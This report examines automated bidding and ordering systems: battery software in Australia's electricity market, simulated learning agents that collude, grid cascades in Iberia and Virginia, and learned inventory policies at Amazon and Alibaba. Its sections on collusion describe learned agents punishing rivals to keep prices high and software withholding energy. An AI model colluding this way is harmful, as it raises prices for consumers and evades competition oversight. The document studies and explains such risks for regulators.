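|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
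| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |

Eschenbaum treats 30% as a threshold above which the software acts as if it counted competitors' profits. Below 30%, the estimated weight is also 1, but all weights fit almost equally well, so the estimate is uninformative. Above 70%, too few intervals involve several owners for a reliable test. Even between 30% and 70%, counting competitors' profits explains at most 28% of the otherwise unexplained behaviour. The rest has some other cause or reflects errors in the estimates.

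He found no effect in bids for frequency services, but the 2,804 changes he tested in those markets would together have shifted less than $5 of competitors' profit, compared with $559,000 in the energy market.

### Placebos, controls and private costs

A lower price hurts every battery that is selling, whoever its provider is, so the same pattern might appear for any group of batteries. To check, Eschenbaum built 500 placebo groups from batteries with other providers and owners, matched to the real group in number and capacity. None improved the fit as much as the real group. The difference was large for Fluence, whose group improved the fit by 9.7%, compared with a placebo average of 2.1%. For Tesla, the improvement was 19.6%, compared with 13.2%, so groups with no connection to Tesla's software improved the fit by about two thirds as much on average.

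A positive control tests whether the method finds an effect that should be there. An owner with two batteries in a region should care equally about both, so the weight on the second battery should be 1. The weight was 1 for Tesla's clients, and the fit improved by 12.4%. The control was uninformative for Fluence's clients because they rarely own two batteries in the same region.

The test could also produce a false result because it uses actual prices, which the software could only forecast when it bid. If so, the effect should be strongest for bids made long before dispatch, when forecasts are poor. Eschenbaum found the opposite. For Tesla, the fit improved by 19.8% for bids made in the last 15 minutes before dispatch and not at all for bids made more than an hour ahead.

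The remaining alternative explanation is a private cost missing from his model, such as extra wear. He calculated how large a constant cost per megawatt-hour would have to be to explain the behaviour equally well. For Fluence it ranged from $8 to $28. For Tesla it was $16 in one band of market share and $59 in another, and in the other two no finite cost was enough. He compares these figures with $11, the largest change in his estimates of the value of stored energy when he varied the numerical settings. He concludes that the required cost exceeds this benchmark in every band, but his table shows one Fluence band below it, at $8. The benchmark also measures only the precision of his calculation, so it is weak evidence about whether a real owner might have an extra cost of $16.

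### The cost and the main objections

Eschenbaum estimates that the withheld energy costs consumers $5.5 million a year, $3.1 million of it through Tesla's software and $2.4 million through Fluence's. In the affected intervals, the owner's best alternative bid would have lowered the price by a median of $1.28 per megawatt-hour and by $2.70 on average. Every customer in the region pays the same price, so at a demand of 6,000 MW, a difference of $1.28 per megawatt-hour comes to $640 in five minutes.

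The batteries themselves gain much less. In some cases, the owner's best change would have raised its own profit but lowered the combined profit of the owner and its competitors with the same provider. In those cases, owners gave up about $34,200 a year and the competitors kept about $64,800. That leaves these batteries about $30,600 a year better off as a group, which is a small reward for a deliberate scheme. Still, a provider that takes a share of its clients' revenue, as Eschenbaum says Tesla normally does, would benefit from a higher total.

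The $5.5 million is a partial-equilibrium estimate, calculated by changing one battery's bid and keeping all other bids fixed. Eschenbaum considers it conservative, because batteries that coordinate fully could move prices further and the number of batteries is growing. But the estimate could also be too high, because others might offer less if one battery offered more. Energy sold at 6 p.m. is also no longer available at 8 p.m., when its absence could raise the price, and his estimate counts only the effect on consumers at 6 p.m.

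He also had to infer which software each battery uses, because the official registration data don't record it. Seven of the 14 links to Tesla are only "probable", mostly inferred from the battery's Tesla hardware, since Tesla usually supplies the software too. All but one of the Fluence links are confirmed. He couldn't observe whether a battery switched providers during the study. Random errors in the list would tend to hide an effect rather than create one, but errors related to ownership or contracts could do either.

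Contracts are perhaps the most serious difficulty. *The state of charge* (pv magazine Australia, 2026) notes that many batteries operate under tolling agreements and similar arrangements, which pass risk and reward to another company and make the batteries' behaviour hard to interpret from outside. Suppose one trading company has bought the output of two batteries with different owners. If it holds back one to protect the other, it is maximising its own profit, but the two might look like competitors in Eschenbaum's data, with software that protects both.

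All of this rests on one working paper by one economist, and the paper contains no response from Tesla or Fluence. Examining the companies' code and training data could settle much of the question, since an outsider can only estimate the weight from bids.

Even a weight close to 1 would not prove that anyone programmed the software to maximise joint profit. Suppose five batteries with the same provider always act together, and the price falls by $10 when each sells 20 MW more. A model fitted only to one battery's records might estimate that each extra megawatt lowers the price by $0.50. The true figure is $0.10, because the five batteries together sold 100 MW more. If each battery is selling 20 MW, the software would calculate that the lower price from selling another megawatt would cost the battery's owner 20 × $0.50, or $10. The actual cost to all five owners together would also be $10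 (100 × $0.10). The software would therefore hold back power as if it were maximising their joint profit, even though it was programmed to maximise only one owner's profit.

### Separate programs that learn to keep prices high

Competing owners could use different software and still end up with high prices. In the classic demonstration, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had programs set prices in a simulated market using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they did not communicate and nobody had instructed them to collude.

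High prices alone do not prove collusion. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that collusion requires enforcement, meaning that rivals punish a firm that undercuts them until undercutting is no longer profitable. They tested this by copying a running market, forcing one program in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's behavior in the two versions. In the pricing game from 2020, the Q-learning rival cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the first program lost money.

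In a simulated financial market, Q-learning programs also came close to the result a cartel would reach, but a program could profit by trading more aggressively, and the others did not punish it. The programs had abandoned aggressive trading because random noise had made it look bad during training. With small language models trained for the pricing game, high profits did not always come with punishment either. Two training methods led to equally high profits, but only one produced agents that punished price cuts, and only in four of nine training runs.

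In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) applied this kind of test to electricity markets. They simulated four generators on a network with seven connection points. Each generator's agent learned how steeply to raise its offers as output increased. After each round, the agent saw its own output and profit and the price at every point, but not the other agents' bids. They trained agents in 18 versions of the market, with and without limits on how much power the lines could carry, at three levels of demand and with three degrees of difference between the generators' costs. Prices were much further above the competitive level when the line limits were in force.

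They then chose three suspicious cases and applied three criteria:

- **Punishment:** They forced one agent to maximise its immediate profit. Under collusion, the others should lower their offers for a while, hurt the deviator and then return to their old bids.
- **Shortsightedness:** They retrained the agents with hardly any memory and almost no interest in future profit. If collusion had kept prices up, offers should fall.
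- **Short-lived gains:** They let the agents take turns choosing the most profitable response to the others' current bids. Under collusion, the first to deviate should gain at first but end up worse off than before.

| Simulated market | Punishment | Shortsightedness | Short-lived gains | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | yes | punishment disappears | yes | consistent with collusion |
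| Low demand, medium cost differences | yes, by two of three rivals | punishment disappears | yes | consistent with collusion |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | no | no punishment to remove | no | market power from the network |

The results on the second criterion were mixed. Without memory and foresight, the agents stopped punishing, but their offers did not reliably fall. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou still count this as support for collusion in the two low-demand cases. They acknowledge that the network explains part of the high prices, since an agent behind a full line can charge more even if it optimizes only for the next round.

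Collusion was also easier to learn in the simulation than it would be in a real market. Demand, costs and the network never changed, which makes it easier to learn how rivals react. Although the agents bid separately, part of the training software had access to information about the whole market, so their learning was not fully independent. The agents ran generators, not batteries, so they didn't have to save energy for later. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou describe their results as an alarm bell rather than a conclusion.

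### What regulators can reach when nobody agreed

The Australian Energy Market Commission makes the market's rules. In a 2024 paper cited by Eschenbaum, its staff argued that algorithmic bidding was already pervasive and that the market was becoming more vulnerable to algorithmic collusion. They also warned that better information can make markets more efficient but also make coordination easier.

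The information disclosed under the 2025 reform seems to have helped battery owners bid more profitably. Eschenbaum could find a different energy bid that would have earned the owner at least a dollar more in 21.7% of the intervals he sampled from before the reform, but in only 8.8% of those from after it. The same information also seems to have brought the rebids of batteries with a shared provider closer together. The Commission could delay publication of the regional figures, which would probably weaken this effect but also make batteries worse at storing energy for the hours when it is most needed.

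The Australian Energy Regulator (AER), which monitors the market, found that renewables and batteries eased pressure on the wholesale market in 2025, as Heynes (2026) reports in *‘One market into many’*. Vorrath (2026), in *Significant shift*, describes a report that attributes lower prices and stronger competition to a near tripling of battery capacity and more diverse ownership of wind and solar plants. These findings are compatible with Eschenbaum's, since batteries can lower prices overall and still hold back some energy.

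Counting owners can understate concentration when several of them use the same bidding software. Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Five owners with 20% each give a score of 2,000. If three of them use the same software provider and the other two each use a different one, the score by provider is 60² + 20² + 20², or 4,400. Eschenbaum found provider scores of 4,620 in New South Wales, 4,180 in Queensland, 4,140 in Victoria and 2,010 in South Australia. In Queensland and Victoria, the provider scores were more than twice the owner scores.

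A monitor could repeat his test with better data if it had a register of which software each battery uses and who holds the contract for its output. The bids are already public and a free copy of the clearing program is available, so a monitor can recompute past market results with different bids. It can't determine the software's goal or the data used in a decision from bids alone, and would have to get that information from the provider's records.

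Competition law is harder to apply. Tran and Yu note that it targets agreements between people and may not reach tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement. How much an authority could do depends on what is keeping prices high. If the software only shares forecasts, each owner is still pursuing its own profit, and the remedy may be to limit how much capacity one provider controls. If the software considers competitors' profits when choosing bids, the authority can at least investigate the company that provides it. Eschenbaum cites competition authorities' warnings about firms that share sensitive data through a common provider or let its default settings replace their own decisions. Investigators could ask whether one client's confidential data influences another client's bids, what goal the provider programmed, and what it told the owners.

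If separate programs have learned to punish each other, an authority has no common provider to question, and possibly nobody knows what the programs are doing. The authority could still copy the programs into a simulator, force one to undercut and watch how the others respond, as Tran and Yu did. That could show that the programs collude, but it would not establish the agreement that the law requires. The rule-maker would then have to change the market, for example by easing the line limits that gave the simulated generators so much power over prices.

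## What happens when many automated systems react to each other

Like the battery software's competing bids in the previous section, the actions of automatic devices may not be independent if the devices respond to the same signal, such as a price, a voltage or the time of day. Each device may do exactly what its owner wants and still add to a swing that none of them would cause alone. A slower version occurs in supply chains, where each company's orders exaggerate those of its customers. Checking each decision separately will not reveal the problem.

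### A price loop that settles and one that grows

Suppose customers pay an electricity price that changes every five minutes, and devices in their homes use less power when the price rises. Each extra megawatt of demand raises the next price by $0.04, and each $1 increase in price cuts demand by 20 MW.

In one interval, demand is 500 MW above normal. This raises the next price to $20 above normal, and demand falls to 400 MW below normal. The following price is then $16 below normal, so demand rises to 320 MW above normal. Each swing is 80% as large as the one before, and after ten intervals demand is only 54 MW above normal.

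More responsive customers sound like an improvement. But if each dollar cuts demand by 30 MW, the swings grow by 20% each time:

| Response to each extra dollar | Start | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 | Interval 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW less demand | +500 MW | −400 MW | +320 MW | −256 MW | +205 MW |
| 30 MW less demand | +500 MW | −600 MW | +720 MW | −864 MW | +1,037 MW |

After 50 minutes, the swing in the second row would exceed 3,000 MW, unless a price cap or the devices' limits stopped it first.

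The individual decisions are sound in both rows. The solver finds the cheapest way to meet the forecast, and customers buy less when power is expensive. Recomputing the dispatches and prices would confirm all of them. The mistake is in the forecast, which sets demand in the next interval equal to demand in the last one, even though the new price is about to change it.

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, proved that prices in such a market settle if the ratio of demand's price response to supply's stays below 1 at every price. In the example, $0.04 per megawatt means that an extra dollar brings out 25 MW of supply. The ratio is therefore 20/25, or 0.8, in the stable case and 30/25, or 1.2, in the unstable one.

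A ratio below 1 is enough to make the market stable, but it is not always necessary. The proof also works with other versions of the ratio, weighted by price and quantity, and the market is stable if any one version stays below 1. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio of ordinary price elasticities (percentage responses) reaches 2, but the market is stable because another weighting gives 0.87. But with the straight-line responses used here, a ratio above 1 always makes the swings grow.

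The condition must hold at every price because supply responds less when power is scarce. If each extra megawatt raises the price by $0.10 instead of $0.04, a $1 price increase adds only 10 MW of supply. If customers cut their use by 20 MW per dollar, the ratio is then 2. The same devices could therefore destabilise the market on the first evening of shortage after steadying it for months.

Volatility can also increase before the ratio reaches 1. Roozbehani and colleagues' upper limit on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio), so it is four times as high at 0.95 as at 0.8.

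A small trial may miss instability that appears when more customers take part. If only a third of the responsive customers in the unstable example see the changing price, they cut 10 MW per dollar, the ratio is 0.4, and the disturbance shrinks from 500 to −200 to 80 MW. Roozbehani and colleagues likewise conclude that a few customers on real-time prices do little harm, but that a large share of the population joining should raise concerns. Their mathematical analysis leaves out full power lines and the limits of power plants.

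### RAND's model of a grid with and without AI

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) also examines what happens as adoption spreads. This working paper for RAND, a US research organisation, adapts a game that other researchers published in 2020. In the game, generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators (companies that manage the demand of many customers) choose how much demand to take on. Generators want low costs and aggregators want high revenue, but all of them incur a penalty if total production and total demand differ. Social welfare is the aggregators' benefit minus both the generators' costs and the penalty.

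In each round, the simulation picks one player at random and lets it change its choice, unless a communication failure has cut it off. The player usually takes a profitable option, but not always the best one:

probability of an option = exp(T × its payoff) / sum of exp(T × payoff) over all options

A higher T makes mistakes rarer. When two options' payoffs differ by 1, a player picks the worse one 12% of the time if T is 2 and 0.7% of the time if T is 5.

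Tapia and colleagues modelled four advantages that AI might give a player and tested them one at a time. They varied the number of adopters from one generator and one aggregator to twelve of each, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting.

| Advantage | How they modelled it | Result as more players adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| More options | players with AI consider every possible choice, others only those close to their current one | more and more runs fell to a much worse equilibrium |
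| Speed | players with AI get more turns | runs settled at a stable level |
| Reliability | players with AI are half as likely to lose communication | runs settled at a stable level |
| Better choices | players with AI have a higher T | runs settled at a stable level |

More options turned out to be harmful because they allow larger mistakes. Suppose production and demand match, and a player without AI can change its output by at most 10 MW. The next player can usually correct a bad choice of that size. A player with AI might cut 200 MW by mistake, and the next player may be unable to make up for that or may make another large mistake.

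A few players with wide options helped, because they moved the system towards the best outcome faster while the players without AI acted as a buffer. In the best runs, the welfare score ended near zero. When wide options became common, many runs fell to about −4.5 million and none recovered. Tapia and colleagues name three conditions for this result: players' actions are unconstrained, a significant share of players use AI, and there is some chance of clearly inefficient choices. They suggest limiting the range of actions, keeping people in oversight roles or using AI where its mistakes matter less.

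The paper is weak evidence about real AI. No player in the simulation uses a trained model. The players "with AI" follow the rule from the 2020 game, and the players "without AI" follow the same rule with fewer options, so the experiment compares large steps with small ones. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the 2020 game. Their version had a high-welfare outcome near zero that the original did not report, which they acknowledge may come from their own settings. The model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. The paper tests one algorithm in one model, and RAND released it without formal peer review.

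### How voltage ran away in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes many interacting factors, including power swings, gaps in voltage control and rapid cuts in output. The outage was the first in Europe linked to voltage that was too high rather than too low.

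In *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, Bialek (2026) explains the physics for non-specialists. Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers it. A power line produces a fairly constant amount, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, so a lightly loaded line pushes the voltage up. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so the remedy for high voltage has to be nearby.

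Power plants can absorb reactive power too. Portugal and Great Britain use wind and solar plants to control voltage, but Spain had its plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. Suppose a solar plant produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. Cutting its output to 50 MW raises the voltage, because the plant then absorbs only 10 units and the lines around it carry less power.

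Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the sequence in the panel's final report:

| Time | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | power swung back and forth across the grid; operators reduced exports and reconnected lines | the swings died down, but the voltage rose |
| from 12:32:00 | large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW | they absorbed less reactive power |
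| 12:32:57 | a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW | the voltage rose further |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar capacity disconnected near Badajoz | the voltage rose further |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnected | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21–12:33:24 | the last links to France disconnected | the grid collapsed |

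Each disconnection pushed the voltage in the same direction and brought the next plant closer to its limit, unlike in the price loop, where each response reverses the previous one.

Automatic controls contributed at several points. Bialek reports that the controls of a renewable plant caused the first swing. Wind and solar plants connect to the grid through inverters, which are electronic devices with many programmable control loops. Engineers do not yet fully understand how large numbers of inverters interact. In 2021, similar swings appeared and disappeared for no apparent reason in northern Scotland, where wind farms dominate.

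During the cascade, protection devices disconnected plants to save equipment from high voltage. Some devices had thresholds below the required level, and some acted instantly when a short delay might have let a brief spike pass. Someone checking each device against its own settings would have found nothing wrong with many of these disconnections.

The emergency systems also worked as designed, automatically cutting off customers when frequency fell, but this could not stop a collapse driven by voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) points out that cutting off customers can sometimes make high voltage worse. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's simulations, in which additional heavy rotating generators would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

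### What the control room could see

Operators in Spain had a remedy in shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had no time to connect more of them by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Operators had switched some off minutes earlier because the voltage had dipped during the swings. They had less than half a minute between the first large disconnection and the loss of the links to France.

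pv magazine reports that they also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. Rooftop solar systems were mostly invisible to them as well.

EPRI, a US research institute, counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. It warns that rapid switching can outpace the software operators use to check grid security, which typically runs every five or ten minutes. Two large Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review and supplied some of the data, so they had an interest in how it treated the system operator. The system operator, Red Eléctrica, had interests too, and in its own account (2025) it recommended that all generators provide dynamic voltage control and that providers be held to their obligations. The European panel found fault on both sides.

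The causes ENTSO-E lists are fixed control rules, protection settings, manual switching and gaps in regulation, none of which involves a learned system. EPRI notes that the reports it reviewed do not document which decision tools the control room had, so they do not rule out a learned model there, but the panel's explanation does not require one.

In one respect, Spain had too little automation. The panel recommends switching reactors automatically and having wind and solar plants respond to the voltage instead of their own output. This kind of control counteracts a voltage rise, whereas the fixed ratio made the rise worse.

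### Data centres that left together

A smaller event in northern Virginia had a similar cause. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid almost at once. NERC's incident review traces the drop to a failed lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line.

Automatic equipment disconnected the line and tried several times to reconnect it, which is sensible because most such faults clear quickly. This one did not, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Many data centres have backup systems that count such dips and, after three within a minute, switch the building to its own power supply. The building stays on that supply until someone reconnects it manually.

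The loss of so much demand raised the grid's frequency and voltage. Operators disconnected capacitors, which produce reactive power, to lower the voltage, and there was no blackout. They could see the demand disappear, but the counters that caused the drop belonged to customers.

An ordinary N-1 study of the line's failure would probably not have predicted the loss of 1,500 MW of demand, because it would have needed to model the customers' counters. Again, the cause was conventional automation with fixed settings, and it made no difference whether the data centres were running AI.

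| | Iberia, April 2025 | Virginia, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared signal | rising voltage | repeated voltage dips |
| What disconnected | more than 2,500 MW of generation | about 1,500 MW of demand |
| Main effect | each disconnection raised the voltage and triggered more | one large step, with no further cascade |
| Manual action | too slow to connect more reactors | enough to bring the voltage down |
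| Learned system among the reported causes | no | no |

### Homes, cars and market schedules

Home devices played a part in Iberia too. In the last minute or so before the collapse, the power that local networks drew from the main grid rose by about 317 MW. The panel attributes this partly to small rooftop solar systems that switched off automatically as the voltage rose. Power Magazine reports that data from two inverter manufacturers showed a clear correlation between high voltage on the main grid and these shutdowns. One rooftop system is too small to matter to a system operator, but thousands with similar settings can switch off at about the same time, with the same effect as losing a power station, and nobody supervises them as a group.

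Like a change in voltage, a scheduled time can make many systems react at once. EPRI notes that power plants change output together when market schedules change on the hour, and that this has contributed to power swings. A ramp limit restricts how many megawatts a plant or device may change per minute. ENTSO-E found that plants without ramp limits sometimes changed output so quickly that the effect was comparable to switching equipment on or off.

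Electric cars concern grid planners because many can start charging at once, although they are not among the reported causes of either event. If 100,000 cars charge at 7 kilowatts each and all start when a cheap tariff begins at midnight, demand jumps by 700 MW. Great Britain's smart-charging regulations of 2021 therefore require new home chargers to add a random delay, of up to ten minutes by default. Spread evenly over those ten minutes, the same cars would add 70 MW a minute, which power plants can follow more easily. Demand would still be 700 MW higher at the end of the ten minutes.

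### Slower responses and better forecasts

We can compare remedies using the unstable price loop, in which each dollar added to the price cuts demand by 30 MW. The table assumes that the devices themselves caused the first 500 MW.

| Remedy | Start | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 | Interval 4 | Interval 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | −600 | 720 | −864 | 1,037 | −1,244 |
| Ramp limit of 200 MW per interval | 500 | 300 | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
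| Forecast that averages the last two intervals | 500 | −300 | −120 | 252 | −79 | −104 |
| Devices move only halfway to their new target | 500 | −50 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The ramp limit stops the swings from growing but leaves a permanent swing of 100 MW in each direction. Moving demand only halfway to the devices' target works much better here. After the first price increase of $20, that target is 600 MW below normal. Halfway from 500 MW above normal to 600 MW below is 50 MW below, so the next price is only $2 from normal. A designer could get a similar effect by letting a random half of the devices respond in each interval.

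Averaging past demand stabilizes this example, but it is less reliable in general. In Roozbehani and colleagues' simulations, forecasts based on past demand could stabilize markets with a ratio of up to about 3 after small disturbances. When the ratio exceeded 1.05, none of these forecasts could stabilize the market from every starting point.

A forecast that includes the customers' response addresses the cause. Suppose new demand of 500 MW arrives and stays. The software finds the price at which the forecast matches the response, $9.09 above normal. At that price, customers cut 273 MW, so demand ends up 227 MW higher, which raises the price by 227 × $0.04, or $9.09. The market reaches its new level in one step.

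This requires knowing how customers will respond. If the software uses a response of 20 MW per dollar when the true figure is 30, it sets the price $11.11 above normal and forecasts 278 MW of extra demand, but the actual increase is only 167 MW. Customers could submit bids, as large batteries do, to give the solver their demand at each price in advance. In Roozbehani and colleagues' model they submit none, and the system operator learns of their response only afterward.

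The European panel's remedies for Spain are closer to the slower responses in the table. It recommends stricter connection rules or different controller settings to smooth out rapid changes in output. Red Eléctrica had already asked for mechanisms to reduce sudden large changes in power flows. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and its mandate does not include monitoring whether anyone follows them.

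## Learned policies for ordering stock

Several large retailers now use policies trained with reinforcement learning or closely related methods to order stock. Unlike the agents that switch power lines, these policies already run outside the simulator, and the retailers have published results from live trials.

### The newsvendor rule

The textbook starting point is the newsvendor problem, which dates from 1951. A vendor must buy newspapers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Each paper too few costs the profit on a lost sale, written Cu. Each paper too many costs the loss on an unsold copy, written Co. The most profitable order is the quantity that covers demand with probability

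Cu / (Cu + Co)

Suppose a shop buys an item for $6, sells it for $10 and can clear leftovers at $4. Each missed sale loses $4 of profit (Cu) and each leftover loses $2 (Co), so the fraction Cu/(Cu + Co) is 2/3. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, it stays below 113 about two thirds of the time, so the shop should order about 113.

The shop should stop at the 113th item because its expected gain and loss are equal. It sells with a probability of one third, for an expected gain of $1.33, and stays unsold with a probability of two thirds, for an expected loss of $1.33. The expected profit is about $335, compared with $328 if the shop ordered the average demand. The costs matter more than this small difference suggests. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a version in which leftovers are worthless. Co would then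 be $6 in this example, and the shop should order only 92.

Most goods keep longer than a newspaper. For these, a retailer can follow a base-stock policy, using the same fraction to set a target for its total stock, including goods already on the way, and ordering whatever is missing at each review. The target has to cover demand over the review interval plus the lead time (the delay between order and delivery). Suppose a product sells an average of 20 units a day with a standard deviation of 8, the retailer reviews its stock weekly, and delivery takes seven days. Average demand over those 14 days is 280, with a standard deviation of about 30, so the target must be 318 to cover demand 90% of the time. If the retailer has 250 units on hand and on the way, it orders 68. A planner can predict how this order would change, since ten more units on the shelf would mean ten fewer in the order.

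### What breaks the rule at scale

Real lead times vary. If delivery is equally likely to take 3 or 11 days, the average is still 7 days, but the standard deviation of demand during the lead time rises from 30 units to 85.

The base-stock rule also assumes that customers wait when a product is out of stock. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which only 15% to 23% of customers were willing to wait. The rest may buy elsewhere, so the rule can order stock for customers who have already left. When lead times are long, ordering the same quantity every time can work better than the base-stock rule.

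Lost sales also hide demand. If 100 people want a product and the shop has 80 units, its records show 80 sales. Statisticians call such demand data censored. A forecast based on those records will be too low, so the next order may be too small. Amazon, where most of the *Deep Inventory Management* team worked, estimates the missing demand from visits to the product's web page. Suppose 600 visits while the product was in stock led to 60 sales, and another 400 people visited after it sold out. At the same rate, those 400 would have bought 40 units, so the estimated demand is 100. This assumes that people who saw the product was unavailable would have bought it as often as the earlier visitors did.

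Products may also have to share limited space. Suppose 1,000 products like the shop's item share a warehouse with room for 100,000 units. Ordering 113 of each would require room for 113,000. If the software adds a $1 charge for space to the cost of each unit, that cost rises to $7, so Cu and Co are both $3 and each order falls to 100, which exactly fills the warehouse. The $1 is a shadow price, like the one for a full power line, and it lets the software decide on each product separately.

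Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, trained a neural network to forecast such prices for Amazon. Only one history of Amazon's capacity limits exists, so they tested the network on many artificial ones with a similar structure. They report improvements over older methods of up to 50% in some cases, but only in simulation.

### Training on replayed demand

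Madeka and colleagues train an ordering policy in a simulator that replays historical data. For each product, the simulator takes demand, prices and purchase costs from the records, draws lead times from a forecast, and replaces the original orders with the new policy's.

In the invented example below, orders arrive after a week, and both policies start with 100 units. The old policy ordered 100 units a week, while the candidate would have ordered 120.

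| Week | Demand | Old policy: available | Old policy: sold | Candidate: available | Candidate: sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 140 | 110 | 110 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| 4 | 130 | 120 | 120 | 160 | 130 |

At the shop's prices, the old policy earns $2,200 after paying for its three deliveries. The candidate earns $2,140 and has 30 units left over, so it finishes $60 behind if those units count for nothing and $60 ahead if they are worth $4 each. Madeka and colleagues warn that the value given to leftover stock can make a policy more or less cautious, although it made little difference in their own tests. The replay also needs the estimate of censored demand, because the sales record for week 2 shows only 110 units.

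To improve the candidate policy, the training program calculates how slightly different orders would have changed its profit. One more unit arriving in week 2 would have sold, adding $4. One more arriving in week 3 would have been left over at the end, costing $6 if leftover stock is given no value. The program adjusts the policy's neural network to order a little more in situations like the first and a little less in situations like the second, and repeats this for tens of thousands of products. This method, called DirectBackprop, can calculate these improvements because the simulator consists of simple arithmetic, whereas most reinforcement learning has to find them by trial and error.

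Replaying past records to test an ordering policy is valid only if the retailer's orders do not change demand, prices or supply. If customers would have wanted 140 units in week 2 whatever the retailer had ordered, the same record can be used to test any policy.

The assumption is reasonable for a single order for a whole country, according to *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025). It becomes unreliable when the software also decides where to put the goods. If a retailer has always kept most of its stock in New York, its records contain little evidence of what would happen if the stock were elsewhere.

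Deliveries can depend on the order too. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, note that a supplier asked for 100 units may send 75, or send them in several shipments. They trained a second model to predict deliveries and added it to the simulator. In simulation, a policy trained with this model earned 18% more than a newsvendor baseline, compared with 10% more for a policy trained on simple, complete deliveries. The researchers still assume that the amount a supplier has available does not depend on the retailer's orders. This assumption could fail in a shortage, when inflated orders can also amplify swings along the supply chain.

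### Amazon's simulations and field trials

Madeka and colleagues used weekly records of 80,000 products from April 2017 to August 2019 and reserved the last 19 weeks for testing. The table shows each policy's discounted profit as a percentage of what an "oracle" with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned.

| Policy | Starting with no stock | Starting with the stock actually held | Starting with the newsvendor rule's stock |
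|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor rule | 29.3% | 61.6% | 65.5% |
| Newsvendor rule rescaled for lead times | 47.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Augmented random search | 55.9% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| DirectBackprop | 58.4% | 74.1% | 79.3% |

In the last column, DirectBackprop earned 21% more than the newsvendor rule (23% in the paper's text). But it earned only 7% more than the rescaled rule, so a simple correction accounts for much of the gain. With the stock actually held, a method that improves the policy through random changes did better than DirectBackprop.

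The field trials are stronger evidence because Amazon randomly assigned products to the learned policy or to its existing system. The first trial covered 10,000 products for 26 weeks. Madeka and colleagues report that inventory fell by 12%, plus or minus 6 percentage points, and that revenue did not change measurably. Andaz and colleagues later put the reduction at 15.2% and reported two more trials, of the policy trained on realistic deliveries.

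| Trial | Inventory | Sales | Reward (revenue minus purchases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: simple deliveries | −15.2% | no clear change | no clear change |
| 2: realistic deliveries | +11.1% | +3.4% | +3.5% |
| 3: realistic deliveries | +3.3% | +1.8% | +2.7% |

The first policy reduced inventory, while the later ones held more stock and sold more. A planner who judged the policies by inventory alone would have rejected the two that increased the reward. Amazon reported these figures itself, and outsiders can't rerun the trials.

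### Alibaba's readable order rule

The largest deployment in recent papers is at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes Alibaba staff, reports that since October 2025 one policy has ordered stock for all the products that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall platform. The policy covers more than 100,000 products and about 20 main warehouses, with over a million product-warehouse combinations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this deployment with earlier evidence, which it describes as limited to benchmarks, but that description overlooks Amazon's trials.

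Amazon's first policy output the order quantity directly, because theory shows that base-stock rules are not optimal when customers leave and lead times vary. Alibaba instead used a base-stock rule. Its neural network chooses five coefficients, one each for recent sales, long-term sales, a short-term forecast, a long-term forecast and a constant. The software multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds the results to get the target stock.

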